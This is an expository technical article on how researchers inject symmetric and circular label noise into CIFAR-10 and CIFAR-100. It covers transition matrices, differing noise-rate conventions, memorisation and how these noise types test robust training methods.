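# Symmetric, circular and class-dependent label noise in CIFAR experiments

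## Why researchers put wrong labels into CIFAR, and how the corruption is described

Label noise means wrong labels in the data used to train a classifier. An image classifier assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, and it learns to do this from a training set, a large collection of labeled pictures. Nobody checks every label in a collection that large. Dataset builders often pay non-experts to label the images, or download pictures from a search engine and use the search term as the label, and both methods introduce mistakes. *Learning from Noisy Labels with Deep Neural Networks* (Song, Kim and colleagues, 2020), a survey of 62 training methods, reports that the share of wrong labels in real-world datasets ranges from 8.0% to 38.5%.

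To measure how much damage labeling mistakes do and which training methods withstand them, researchers often take a clean dataset and change some of its labels by a fixed rule. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs, are common choices. Symmetric noise makes every wrong class equally likely, circular noise changes labels to the next class in a fixed order, and asymmetric noise flips labels between chosen similar classes, such as truck to automobile.

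### The two datasets

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton built both datasets from a larger collection called 80 Million Tiny Images. Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* describes 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Each of the ten classes has exactly 5,000 training images and 1,000 test images. The files store each class as a number: airplane (0), automobile (1), bird (2), cat (3), deer (4), dog (5), frog (6), horse (7), ship (8), truck (9). The order is only alphabetical, but circular noise uses it to determine which class comes next. The classes do not overlap. "Automobile" covers sedans and SUVs, "truck" covers only big trucks, and pickup trucks belong to neither.

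CIFAR-100 has the same image format and total number of images as CIFAR-10, but it has 100 classes, each with 500 training images and 100 test images. The classes form 20 superclasses of five. For example, "aquatic mammals" contains beaver, dolphin, otter, seal and whale. Every image has both a fine label (the class) and a coarse label (the superclass), so experimenters who want plausible label errors have a ready-made list of similar classes.

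### What deliberate corruption makes possible

Finding the wrong labels in data from the web requires someone to recheck them. When researchers corrupt CIFAR labels themselves, they keep the originals and treat them as the truth, so they can score a method image by image. *Toward Robustness against Label Noise in Training Deep Discriminative Neural Networks* (2017) does this on CIFAR-10 and reports "recovery accuracy", the share of training images whose original labels a method infers from the corrupted set.

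The experimenter can also set the amount of noise. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) varied the CIFAR-10 labels from uncorrupted to completely random while keeping the images, network and training settings the same. Any change in accuracy then comes from the labels.

The test set stays clean, and CIFAR experiments usually score a classifier by its accuracy on that set. This keeps the classifier's errors separate from errors in the labels. Toner and Storkey (2024), in *Noisy Early Stopping for Noisy Labels*, give the example of eight pictures from a web search for chihuahuas, four of which are muffins. A classifier that identifies every chihuahua and rejects every muffin makes no mistakes, but its accuracy on the noisy labels is only 50%.

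The cost is realism. People do not make mistakes by recipe, which is why other researchers have collected human-labelled versions of CIFAR.

### The transition matrix

A table of probabilities, the transition matrix T, describes the corruption completely. In the convention of Patrini, Rozza and colleagues, in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, the entry in row i and column j is the probability that an image of true class i ends up with label j:

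Tᵢⱼ = p(ỹ = j | y = i)

Here y is the true label and ỹ the label after corruption. Each row sums to 1, because every image receives some label. The diagonal entries are the probabilities that a label survives. For ten classes T has 100 entries and for a hundred classes 10,000, but three classes are enough to see how it works:

| True class | Label: cat | Label: dog | Label: truck |
|---|---|---|---|
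| cat | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| dog | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 |
| truck | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Suppose there are 1,000 images of each class. On average, 600 cats keep their label, 300 become "dog" and 100 become "truck". Of the dogs, 800 keep their label and 200 become "cat", while all the trucks keep theirs. Adding down each column gives the label counts in the dataset the network receives: 800 "cat", 1,100 "dog" and 1,100 "truck". A quarter of the images labelled "cat" show dogs. In total, 600 of the 3,000 labels are wrong, or 20%, though the rate is 40% for cats and zero for trucks.

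The matrix also converts the probabilities of the true classes into probabilities of the labels. If a blurry picture is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, the probability that it is labelled "dog" is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, against 0.40 for "cat" and 0.05 for "truck". In matrix form, the label probabilities are the transpose of T multiplied by the class probabilities. Several training methods use this equation, because anyone who knows T can try to recover the class probabilities from the label probabilities.

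Papers differ on whether the true class goes in the rows or the columns. *Training Convolutional Networks with Noisy Labels* (Sukhbaatar, Bruna and colleagues, 2014) puts it in the columns of its matrix Q, so Q is the transpose of T. The two matrices are identical for symmetric noise but differ for one-way flips, where using one in place of the other can apply a rule meant for trucks to automobiles. Checking whether the rows or the columns sum to 1 usually shows which convention a paper follows.

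### The class-conditional assumption

A single matrix can describe the noise only if the chance of a wrong label depends on nothing but the true class. Researchers call this class-conditional noise and write the assumption as

p(ỹ | y, x) = p(ỹ | y),

where x is the image. Under it, a sharp photograph of a truck from the side and a dark, half-hidden one have exactly the same chance of the label "automobile". A human labeller would slip far more often on the dark one. When the image itself also affects the chance of an error, the noise is instance-dependent, and one table no longer suffices: each image needs its own row of probabilities.

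Patrini and colleagues call the class-conditional model an approximation of real corruption. They defend it for fine-grained categories, such as dog breeds or bird species, where a non-expert cannot tell two classes apart in any picture. That defence is weaker for CIFAR-10, because most people can tell a cat from a dog, and when they fail, the particular picture is probably part of the reason.

The model also cannot represent images that belong to none of the classes. Sukhbaatar and colleagues treat such outliers as a separate kind of noise and simulate them by adding unrelated images with random labels to CIFAR-10. Because the model draws each label independently, it also cannot reproduce the errors of a labeller who misunderstands the instructions and mislabels a whole batch.

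### From matrix to corrupted training set

Once T is fixed, the procedure is short:

1. Read the true label of a training image.
2. Take the row of T for that class and draw a new label with those probabilities. The draw often returns the original label.
3. Repeat for every training image and store the resulting list once.
4. Train the network on the untouched images with the stored labels.
5. Measure accuracy on the test set with its original labels.

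In Python, steps 1 to 3 take a few lines:

```python
rng = np.random.default_rng(seed)
noisy = np.array([rng.choice(len(T), p=T[y]) for y in labels])
np.save("noisy_labels.npy", noisy)
```

Storing the list matters because training passes over the same images many times; each full pass is an epoch. If the program drew new labels in every epoch, a cat from the table above would be labeled "cat" in about 60 epochs out of 100, and the errors would largely average out. With a stored list, a cat mislabeled "truck" keeps that label in every epoch. Zhang and colleagues use this consistency to explain how their networks can fit random labels at all.

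### Two meanings of "40% noise"

The percentage in a paper is normally the nominal noise rate, the setting the experimenter gave the generator. The actual noise rate is the share of training labels that are wrong after corruption. When the classes are equal in size, the actual rate is, on average, 1 minus the mean of the diagonal of T. In the three-class example, that gives 1 − (0.6 + 0.8 + 1)/3 = 0.2.

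Chance alone makes the actual noise rate differ slightly from the chosen flip probability. At a flip probability of 40%, the expected number of wrong labels in CIFAR-10 is 20,000, with a standard deviation of about 110, so the actual rate is usually within half a percentage point of 40%.

Two papers that both report 40% noise may have trained on quite different numbers of wrong labels, because they may define the noise rate differently. Zhang and colleagues corrupt a label with probability p by replacing it with "a uniform random class", which can be the true class. On CIFAR-10 this leaves a tenth of the selected labels unchanged, so a nominal 40% yields 36% wrong labels. On CIFAR-100 the same rule would yield 39.6%. The usual asymmetric recipe for CIFAR-10 flips labels in only five of the ten classes, so the actual rate is half the stated one.

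### Cross-entropy and memorisation

The standard way to train a classifier is to minimise cross-entropy. For each image the network outputs one probability per class, and the cross-entropy loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gives to the stored label. The loss is 0.11 for a probability of 0.9 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the average loss. *Early-Learning Regularization Prevents Memorization of Noisy Labels* (Liu, Razavian and colleagues, 2020) shows that the label affects this adjustment only through a difference, the output probabilities minus a vector with 1 at the labelled class and 0 elsewhere. Take a cat picture for which the network outputs 0.90 cat, 0.08 dog and 0.02 truck. With the correct label the difference is (−0.10, 0.08, 0.02). Training pushes each output in the direction opposite to its sign, so the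 picture moves the network slightly further towards "cat". With the wrong label "dog" the difference is (0.90, −0.92, 0.02), which pushes the network away from "cat" and towards "dog" about nine times as strongly.

This imbalance leads the network to memorise individual wrong labels. Early in training, the outputs are similar for all images, so each image has about the same influence on the weight updates and the correctly labelled majority determines their overall direction. Once the network has learned the general pattern, the correctly labelled images contribute almost nothing to the updates and the mislabelled ones dominate. Liu and colleagues proved that this sequence occurs even in a simple linear classifier separating two clouds of points in many dimensions. They also observed it in ResNet-34, a 34-layer image network, on CIFAR-10 with 40% of the labels flipped at random. The network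 at first predicted the true class even for many of the mislabelled images, then later switched to their wrong labels. A follow-up, *Using Early-Learning Regularization to Classify Real-World Noisy Data* (2021), reports that with 20% symmetric noise, a network trained with plain cross-entropy had memorised almost all the wrong labels by epoch 50.

Large networks seem able to memorise almost anything. Zhang and colleagues gave CIFAR-10 completely random labels and trained a small version of Inception, another image network, with about 1.6 million weights. It reached 100% accuracy on the training set and 9.78% on the test set, about what guessing would achieve. With the true labels and the same settings, it reached 85.75% on the test set. It is still unclear why networks with this capacity generalise at all on real data, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) discusses the random-label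 result as part of that question.

When only some of the labels are wrong, a network learns real patterns first and memorises the noise later. In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks*, Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2017) replaced 20% to 80% of the labels with random ones. Accuracy on held-out images peaked before the network had fitted its training set, then fell as it fitted the noise. They also found that dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, slows memorisation more than it harms learning on real data. But dropout does not fully prevent memorisation. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, Song and colleagues show a large gap in test accuracy between clean and noisy training even with dropout and other common safeguards.

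### From coin flips to CIFAR

Researchers modelled label errors as random flips long before CIFAR. In *Learning From Noisy Examples*, Angluin and Laird (1988) studied problems with two classes, where the learner independently receives each example's correct label with probability 1 − η and the opposite label with probability η. Their illustration is a customs official who learns to recognise smugglers from past searches, some of which missed the hidden goods.

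They required η to be below 1/2, since at 1/2 the labels carry no information. They also worked out that as η approaches that limit, the learner needs many more examples to tell good rules from bad. The correct rule disagrees with a share η of the labels, while a rule that is wrong on a share d of cases disagrees with a share η + d(1 − 2η). For a rule that is wrong 20% of the time, the difference is 16 percentage points at η = 0.1 and only 4 at η = 0.4. Ten years later Kearns (1998), in *Efficient Noise-Tolerant Learning From Statistical Queries*, described the model as a common paradigm for experimental research in machine learning.

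In *Learning with Noisy Labels* (2013), Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues gave each of the two classes its own flip rate and required the rates to sum to less than 1. This is the smallest case of the class-conditional model, with a 2 × 2 transition matrix. Their experiments already followed the modern protocol of flipping training labels at chosen rates and measuring accuracy against the clean labels.

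Researchers soon extended this work to ten classes and deep networks. In 2014 Sukhbaatar and colleagues used a full transition matrix to corrupt CIFAR-10 training labels, leaving the test labels unchanged, and varied both the noise level and the number of training images. They compared an ordinary network with one that had an extra layer for learning the matrix. The extra layer helped most when the noise was heavy and the training set was large. In 2017 Patrini and colleagues used all three kinds of flip in one set of CIFAR experiments. They applied symmetric noise to both datasets, flipped labels between similar classes in CIFAR-10, and flipped labels circularly within each superclass in CIFAR-100.

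## Uniform flipping: every wrong class equally likely

Symmetric noise is the simplest of the three types because the experimenter chooses only the noise rate r. In *A Survey on Deep Learning with Noisy Labels*, Cordeiro and Carneiro (2020) consider it unlikely to reflect real labelling mistakes but describe it as the main baseline for experiments in the field.

Some generators pick the new label only from the wrong classes, while others draw it from all the classes, as Zhang and colleagues did. Both procedures are called symmetric noise, and papers usually report r as the noise rate for either one. On CIFAR-10 the difference amounts to thousands of labels, and at r = 90% it determines whether the training labels are usable at all.

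### The two matrices

Take K classes. If the generator excludes the true class, the transition matrix is

Tᵢᵢ = 1 − r, and Tᵢⱼ = r/(K − 1) for j ≠ i.

If it redraws from all K classes, the matrix is

Tᵢᵢ = 1 − r + r/K, and Tᵢⱼ = r/K for j ≠ i.

The extra r/K on the diagonal is the chance that a label is redrawn and the draw returns the true class. The actual noise rate is r under exclusion but only r(K − 1)/K under redrawing. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* (2026) gives the same conversion and uses the term "noise rate" only for the smaller number. Multiplying the actual noise rate under redrawing by K/(K − 1) gives r, so making half of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong by redrawing requires an r of 55.6%.

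In Python the two matrices differ by very little:

```python
K, r = 10, 0.9
T_exclude = np.full((K, K), r / (K - 1))
np.fill_diagonal(T_exclude, 1 - r)
T_redraw = np.full((K, K), r / K) + (1 - r) * np.eye(K)
```

In both matrices, every row and every column sums to 1. On average, each CIFAR-10 class therefore gains as many labels as it loses and ends up with about 5,000, so the label counts don't reveal the noise.

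For CIFAR-10, the two rules give these probabilities:

| Nominal rate r | Excluding: true class | Excluding: each wrong class | Redrawing: true class | Redrawing: each wrong class | Redrawing: actual noise rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 80% | 2.2% | 82% | 2% | 18% |
| 40% | 60% | 4.4% | 64% | 4% | 36% |
| 50% | 50% | 5.6% | 55% | 5% | 45% |
| 80% | 20% | 8.9% | 28% | 8% | 72% |
| 90% | 10% | 10% | 19% | 9% | 81% |

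At a nominal 50%, exclusion produces about 25,000 wrong labels and redrawing about 22,500.

### What happens at 90%

With r = 90% and the true class excluded, about 500 of the 5,000 cats in the CIFAR-10 training set keep the label "cat" and about 500 get each of the nine other labels. The same happens to every class, so the images labelled "cat" include about 500 from each of the ten classes, and the label carries no information about the picture. A training method might still sort the images into groups by appearance, but it could match the groups to class names only by luck, and its expected accuracy on the test set would be 10%.

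With redrawing, about 950 cats keep their label and 450 go to each of the other nine classes. Among the images labelled "cat", cats therefore outnumber any other single class by slightly more than two to one, a weak signal that a network can still learn from. *DivideMix* (2020), which introduced a method of treating suspicious images as unlabelled, reports 76.0% test accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a nominal 90% noise. That score is possible only because the generator redraws from all ten classes.

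On CIFAR-100, it hardly matters whether flipping excludes the true class or redraws the label from all 100 classes. At r = 90%, exclusion gives the true class a probability of 10% and each wrong class 0.91%, while redrawing gives 10.9% and 0.9%. The actual noise rates are 90% and 89.1%, respectively, and the true class is at least eleven times as likely as any wrong one under both rules.

*Limited Gradient Descent* (2018) suggests (K − 1)/K, or 90% for CIFAR-10, as the loosest limit on the actual noise rate at which learning is possible. Redrawing labels from all K classes cannot exceed this limit, since even r = 100% leaves a tenth of the CIFAR-10 labels correct by chance. If the true class is excluded from the draw, the noise rate can exceed 90%, and the true class then becomes the least likely label.

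### Who uses which rule

Patrini and colleagues exclude the true class when flipping labels. Their released code sets every off-diagonal entry of the transition matrix to r/(K − 1), draws each label from the matching row, and prints the share of labels that changed. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* (2020) and *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* (2019) also exclude the true class. *Rethinking Weak Supervision in Helping Contrastive Learning* (2023) does too, and adds the usual assumption that the true label remains the most probable one, which on CIFAR-10 holds only for noise rates below 90%.

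*DivideMix*, by contrast, draws new labels from all the classes. Lienen and Hüllermeier (2023) do the same in *Mitigating Label Noise through Data Ambiguation* and point out that the draw can return the correct label. The code for *ELR+*, an extended version of the early-learning method of Liu and colleagues, also draws from all the classes. Its CIFAR-100 data loader sets aside 5,000 images for validation, shuffles the remaining 45,000, and gives each of the first r × 45,000 a random class from 0 to 99. In the instructions, r is the noise rate. At r = 0.8, the loader selects 36,000 images, but about 360 of them get their own label back, so the actual rate is about 79.2%. The same rule on CIFAR-10 would give about 72%.

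Some researchers have warned against mixing the two. In *Derivative Manipulation for General Example Weighting*, Wang, Hua and colleagues (2019) exclude the true class and note that redrawing makes the actual noise rate "quite different" when there are few classes, as in CIFAR-10. They cite Tanaka and colleagues (2018) and Kim and colleagues (2019) as examples of redrawing and decline to compare results with them. *DivideMix* also separates the two, reporting its results under exclusion in a different table.

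The warning matters most at high rates. On CIFAR-10, a nominal 90% rate with redrawing gives 81% wrong labels, so the closest match in a paper that excludes the true class is its 80% column. Matching the two 80% columns instead compares 72% wrong labels with 80%. At that nominal rate, the true class is 3.5 times as likely as each wrong class with redrawing, but only 2.25 times as likely when the true class is excluded.

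At lower rates the choice may have little effect on accuracy, though the evidence is thin. *Which Strategies Matter for Noisy Label Classification?* (Shin, Ha and colleagues, 2020) tests its method under both rules at a stated noise rate of 40%. The method scored 94.1% with redrawing and 94.0% with exclusion on CIFAR-10, and 74.2% and 74.0% on CIFAR-100. However, the paper lists the redrawing results beside scores for three older methods (bootstrapping, forward correction and mixup), and those scores are identical on both datasets to the ones *DivideMix* gives for 20% noise. The older methods' scores probably come from 20% noise, and it is unclear whether the 94.1% does too.

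### When the description and the data disagree

A paper's description does not always make clear which rule was used. Cordeiro and Carneiro distinguish the two variants by name, "symm-inc" and "symm-exc", but print the same probability, η/(C − 1), for both (η is the noise rate and C the number of classes). *A Study on the Impact of Data Augmentation* (2022) likewise includes the true label among the options and prints η/(C − 1). This formula cannot be right when the true label is included, because adding η/(C − 1) for each of the C classes to the 1 − η probability of leaving the label unchanged gives a total above 1. For ten classes and η = 0.4, the total would be 1.044.

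Papers from 2026 use different conventions. *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks* starts from a redraw but states the noise rate as the share of labels that become wrong, so its percentages mean the same as those of a paper that excludes the true class. *HamBR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2026) almost certainly redraws from all ten classes, although it describes flips to "other classes" with probability r. At r = 90% on CIFAR-10, it reports 62.3% accuracy for its method and 30.8% for plain cross-entropy, and both would be near 10% if the true class were excluded. Its networks were pre-trained, which helps with grouping similar images but not with learning which group is labelled "cat".

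The simplest remedy is to compare the corrupted labels with the originals and publish the fraction that differ, as the code of Patrini and colleagues does. This takes one line, `(noisy != labels).mean()`, and removes the ambiguity however the recipe is worded.

### Rates in common use

*DivideMix* uses 20%, 50%, 80% and 90% on both datasets. Cordeiro and Carneiro compare methods at the same four rates in their survey, and Peng and colleagues still use them for CIFAR-10 in 2026, but report only 20% and 50% on CIFAR-100. Lienen and Hüllermeier chose 25%, 50% and 75%. Wang and colleagues used 20%, 40% and 60% on CIFAR-100 and 20%, 40% and 80% on CIFAR-10. They exclude the true class when flipping labels, so at a 90% rate the CIFAR-10 labels would have carried no information about the true class.

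### Coin flips and exact fractions

A second, smaller choice is whether to corrupt each label independently with a fixed probability or to corrupt an exact fraction of the dataset. *KNN-enhanced Deep Learning Against Noisy Labels* and Wang and colleagues describe the first method. *Symmetric Cross Entropy for Robust Learning with Noisy Labels* describes flipping "a given proportion" of the samples, and the *ELR+* loader selects an exact number of images. Lienen and Hüllermeier use both wordings in the same paragraph.

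Chance barely changes the actual noise rate across all 50,000 labels, but it has a larger effect on the rate within a single class. At r = 40% with exclusion, a CIFAR-100 class of 500 images has 200 wrong labels on average, with a standard deviation of about 11. Among a hundred classes, a few will normally have a noise rate below 36% or above 44%. Corrupting an exact fraction of the whole training set barely reduces this variation, since it fixes only the total number of wrong labels, not the number in each class. An experimenter who wants every class to have the same noise rate has to select the images class by class.

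If the generator redraws labels, selecting an exact fraction of images also does not guarantee an exact noise rate. At r = 50% on CIFAR-10, it selects exactly 25,000 images, but a random number of them get their own label back. On average, 22,500 labels end up wrong, with a standard deviation of about 47.

### What symmetric noise tests

Uniform noise weakens the evidence for the true class without pointing to any particular alternative. With redrawing at rate r, an image that belongs to a class with probability q receives that class's label with probability

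(1 − r)q + r/K.

Suppose a blurry CIFAR-10 picture is a cat with probability 0.7 and a dog with probability 0.3. At r = 50% the label is "cat" with probability 0.40, "dog" with probability 0.20 and each of the other eight classes with probability 0.05. The gap between cat and dog has halved, but their order stays the same at any r below 100%. A sufficiently flexible network trained on unlimited data with these labels would still rank cat first.

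The damage comes from the limited size of real training sets. At 40% noise with exclusion, about 3,000 cats keep their label and about 222 go to each wrong class. No visual feature separates the 222 cats labelled "truck" from the 3,000 labelled "cat", because the flips are random, so the network can fit them only by memorising each one. *DivideMix* shows the effect on plain cross-entropy training on CIFAR-10 at a nominal 50% noise, where test accuracy peaks at 79.4% but averages 57.9% over the last ten epochs.

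Symmetric noise therefore tests how many wrong labels a method can tolerate and how well it avoids memorising errors that have no pattern. The lack of a pattern also makes the errors fairly easy to find. Shin and colleagues trained DenseNet, an image network, with 40% noise and examined the training images at epoch 50. Under symmetric noise, most of the wrongly labelled images had a high loss. The probability the network gave to their labels stayed close to zero from one epoch to the next, whereas it varied more for correctly labelled images. Under asymmetric noise, the losses of the two groups looked alike. The common approach of keeping only low-loss images thus has an advantage when the noise is symmetric.

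The same team also mixed the two kinds of noise, keeping the stated total at 40%. With only asymmetric noise, ordinary training reached 71.8% on CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose to 79.6% when 10 of the 40 points were symmetric and to 81.2% when 20 were. Their own method's lead over ordinary training shrank from 14.4 points to 4.9. They conclude that symmetric noise does not require sophisticated algorithms. That conclusion is reasonable at moderate noise rates but not at high ones. At a nominal 80% symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, *DivideMix* reports 93.2% for its method and 62.9% for cross-entropy, even at the best epoch of each.

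Uniform noise is also convenient for theory. Under redrawing, the average loss on the corrupted labels has two parts:

(1 − r) × (average loss on the true labels) + (r/K) × (average over images of the sum of the losses for all K possible labels)

A loss is called symmetric if its values for all K labels add up to the same number whatever the network outputs. The second part is then a constant, so the classifier that minimises the loss on corrupted labels also minimises it on clean ones. According to *Symmetrization of Loss Functions for Robust Training of Neural Networks*, Ghosh and colleagues established this result in 2015 and 2017. One symmetric loss is 1 minus the probability of the given label, a form of mean absolute error, which always adds up to K − 1 over all the labels. Cross-entropy is not symmetric, because its sum over the labels depends on the network's outputs.

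The guarantee is about which classifier is best and doesn't ensure that training will find it. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-100 with clean labels, it reached 8.2% accuracy with mean absolute error and 70.0% with cross-entropy.

### What it cannot test

Under symmetric noise, a mislabelled image is equally likely to receive any wrong class, so the training set has no large group of cats systematically labelled "dog" for a method to detect. Success under symmetric noise is therefore weak evidence that a method can handle confusion between particular classes.

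*Mitigating Memorization in Sample Selection for Learning with Noisy Labels* (2021) chooses which images to trust using both the given label and a "penalty label", which represents the classes that tend to supply the errors. Under symmetric noise, the ideal penalty label gives every other class the same weight, 1/(K − 1), and the paper proves that adding it doesn't change the ranking of the images.

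A simple score shows why. Let p be the probability the network gives to an image's label, and subtract the average probability of the other classes. Those probabilities sum to 1 − p, so the score is

p − (1 − p)/(K − 1) = (Kp − 1)/(K − 1).

This depends only on p and rises with it, so it ranks the images exactly as p does. An experiment with symmetric noise therefore could not show whether the penalty is useful.

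*DivideMix* uses label refinement, which blends each given label with the network's own prediction before training on it. Removing this component lowers the best CIFAR-10 accuracy by 0.1 points at 20% symmetric noise and 0.2 points at 80%, and leaves it unchanged at 50%. Under 40% asymmetric noise, the same change lowers it by 5.7 points. Someone who had tested only symmetric noise up to 80% could reasonably have left label refinement out of the method.

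## Circular flipping: each class into the next

Circular noise flips each label with probability r to the next class in the list, and the last class flips to the first. Every class therefore has only one possible wrong label. In CIFAR-10, all mislabelled cats are labelled "deer", whereas symmetric noise spreads them over the other nine classes.

### The matrix and its ten flips

Han, Yao and colleagues (2018), in *Co-teaching*, call the recipe "pair flipping". Their matrix has 1 − r on the diagonal, r in the next column and zeros elsewhere. For four classes it looks like this:

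| True class | Label 0 | Label 1 | Label 2 | Label 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 − r | r | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 − r | r | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 − r | r |
| 3 | r | 0 | 0 | 1 − r |

For any number of classes K, one line of Python builds it:

```python
T = (1 - r) * np.eye(K) + r * np.roll(np.eye(K), 1, axis=1)
```

On CIFAR-10, circular flipping allows ten label changes: airplane → automobile, automobile → bird, bird → cat, cat → deer, deer → dog, dog → frog, frog → horse, horse → ship, ship → truck and truck → airplane. Each label flips at most once, so a bird image can be relabeled "cat" but never "deer".

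Han and colleagues present the recipe as a simulation of fine-grained classification, in which labellers "may make mistakes only within very similar classes". The matrix has that structure, since each class can be mislabelled as only one other. But the CIFAR-10 classes are in alphabetical order, so most of the pairs look little alike, such as automobile and bird or horse and ship. Some classes that people might confuse are close in the order but not adjacent: deer comes between cat and dog, and truck wraps round to airplane, one place before automobile. The list includes none of the five flips that Patrini and colleagues chose for their similarity.

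Circular noise moves a share r of each class's labels to the next class. Each class gains about as many labels as it loses, so each label still has about 5,000 images. The actual noise rate equals the nominal rate, apart from random variation, because labels in every class are flipped at rate r and a flipped label is always wrong. At r = 45%, about 22,500 of the 50,000 training labels are wrong.

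### Why 45%

Hard tests with circular noise usually use a 45% rate. Han and colleagues wanted "extremely noisy" labels, with almost half of them wrong, and they cite earlier work on fine-grained crowdsourcing in which 45% of labels were wrong. They could not go much higher, because above 50% wrong labels outnumber right ones. At 45%, about 2,750 cat images keep their label and 2,250 are relabeled "deer".

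The margin between the true label and its strongest rival shows how narrow. Under circular noise it is (1 − r) − r = 1 − 2r, whatever the number of classes. Under symmetric noise that excludes the true class, it is 1 − r − r/(K − 1), which is much larger because the wrong labels are spread out. In percentage points:

| Noise rate r | Circular, any K | Symmetric, 5 classes | Symmetric, CIFAR-10 | Symmetric, CIFAR-100 |
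|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 60 | 75 | 77.8 | 79.8 |
| 40% | 20 | 50 | 55.6 | 59.6 |
| 45% | 10 | 43.8 | 50 | 54.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 37.5 | 44.4 | 49.5 |

Han and colleagues compare 45% circular noise with 50% symmetric noise in an illustration with five classes. The true label is more probable than the most likely wrong label by 10 percentage points under circular noise and 37.5 under symmetric noise. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, the circular margin is still 10 points (0.55 against 0.45), but the symmetric margin grows to 44.4 points (0.50 against about 0.056).

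On CIFAR-10, symmetric noise must reach 81% before the true label's margin over each wrong label falls to 10 points, the margin that circular noise leaves at 45%. The two settings are still not equally hard. The true label is about twice as likely as each wrong label under the symmetric noise (19% against 9%), but only 1.2 times as likely under the circular noise. However, the circular training set contains almost three times as many correct labels.

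### What circular noise tests

Circular noise tests whether a method can resist a consistent error. As under symmetric noise, the mislabelled cats look no different from the correctly labelled ones. But a network can learn that cats are often labelled "deer" and then predict "deer" for cats it has never seen. The plain network of Han and colleagues finished with 49.5% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, not far from the 55% of training labels that were correct.

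Circular flipping removes a clue that many methods use, which is that the network usually gives wrong labels a low probability. For example, *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels* (Zhang and Sabuncu, 2018) introduces generalised cross-entropy, a loss function designed to resist label noise. If the network gives a label the probability p, the loss is (1 − p^q)/q, where q is a setting between 0 and 1. Compared with ordinary cross-entropy, this multiplies the image's influence on training by p^q, so improbable labels count for less.

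Suppose the network has learned the label probabilities of CIFAR-10 at 40% noise, and q is 0.7. Under symmetric noise, a cat labelled "cat" has p = 0.6 and a cat labelled "truck" has p = 0.044, so the factor p^q is about six times as large for the correct label. Under circular noise, the wrong label "deer" has p = 0.4, so the factor is only 1.3 times as large for the correct label, and the loss weights the two labels similarly.

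Results from Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Relation Modeling and Distillation for Learning with Noisy Labels*, fit this explanation. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under both kinds of noise. Replacing ordinary cross-entropy with generalised cross-entropy raised accuracy from 62.1% to 81.5% at 40% symmetric noise, but lowered it from 56.6% to 55.2% at 40% circular noise. However, a combination of two other robust losses still reached 80.4% under circular noise.

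#### An error that is easy to undo

Circular noise is hard to resist, but it destroys relatively little information. A picture labeled "deer" can only be a deer or a cat. The true class of a CIFAR-10 image carries log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits of information. A label with 45% circular noise provides 2.33 of those bits, while a label with 50% symmetric noise provides only 0.74.

A method given the transition matrix can exploit this. Forward correction, for instance, multiplies the network's class probabilities by the matrix before comparing them with the noisy labels. *A Simple yet Effective Baseline for Robust Deep Learning with Noisy Labels* (Luo, Zhu and Pfister, 2019) reprints results that Zhang and Sabuncu obtained on CIFAR-100. With the true matrix, forward correction scored about 71% at every noise rate from 10% to 40%, while plain cross-entropy fell from 66.5% to 42.7%. With a matrix estimated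 from the noisy data, forward correction scored 34.4% at 40% noise, below plain cross-entropy.

*Using Trusted Data to Train Deep Networks* (2018) proposes gold loss correction, which estimates the noise matrix from a small set of images with trusted labels. The paper compares uniform noise with "flip" noise, in which mislabelled images from the same class all get the same wrong label. It summarises the test error across eleven noise strengths as the area under the error curve. On CIFAR-100, with 5% of the labels trusted, this figure was 27.1 for flip noise and 42.4 for uniform noise. Without correction, flip noise had the higher figure, at 62.1 compared with 48.8 for uniform noise. Part of the 62.1 comes from noise strengths at which most labels are wrong, where an ordinary network learns the wrong class.

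A good score under circular noise may therefore mean only that a method recovered a very simple matrix. *Generalized Data Weighting via Class-level Gradient Manipulation* (2021) makes this objection. Its method beat nearly all its rivals except at 40% flip noise, where gold loss correction did best. The paper attributes that result to a good estimate of the matrix and adds that the flip assumption "scarcely holds in real-world scenarios".

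#### Choosing a model with noisy labels

Consistent label errors can also mislead a researcher who has no clean labels for comparing models. Under 45% circular noise, a classifier that is wrong on 20% of images and always names the next class when it errs has an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.55 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 53% on the noisy labels. A classifier that is wrong on only 10% of images but never names the next class scores 0.9 × 0.55 = 49.5%, so the worse classifier ranks higher. Symmetric noise at any rate below (K − 1)/K cannot reverse the ranking this way, except by chance in a small sample, because every wrong class is equally likely to be the noisy label.

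Toner and Storkey produced the effect with decision trees, which classify by a sequence of yes-or-no tests. They generated 2,000 artificial data points in three classes and applied about 42% circular noise. The tree depth with the best accuracy on noisy labels had a clean accuracy 18% below the best available. For a small neural network on the same data, both accuracies peaked at almost the same epoch. The size of the effect therefore depends on the kind of mistakes a model makes.

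### Around all 100 classes

On CIFAR-100, the same rule flips each class to the next in alphabetical order, from apple through to worm, which flips back to apple. Neighbouring classes are even less alike than on CIFAR-10. For example, beaver flips to bed, and bed to bee. Only six of the hundred flips stay within a superclass: bee → beetle, bottle → bowl, keyboard → lamp, leopard → lion, porcupine → possum and telephone → television.

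At 45% noise, a CIFAR-100 class of 500 images keeps about 275 correct labels. By chance, about one class in a hundred will have more wrong labels than right ones, but this practically never happens on CIFAR-10. The published code of Han and colleagues always uses the same random seed for the noise, so the same classes end up mostly mislabeled in every repeated run.

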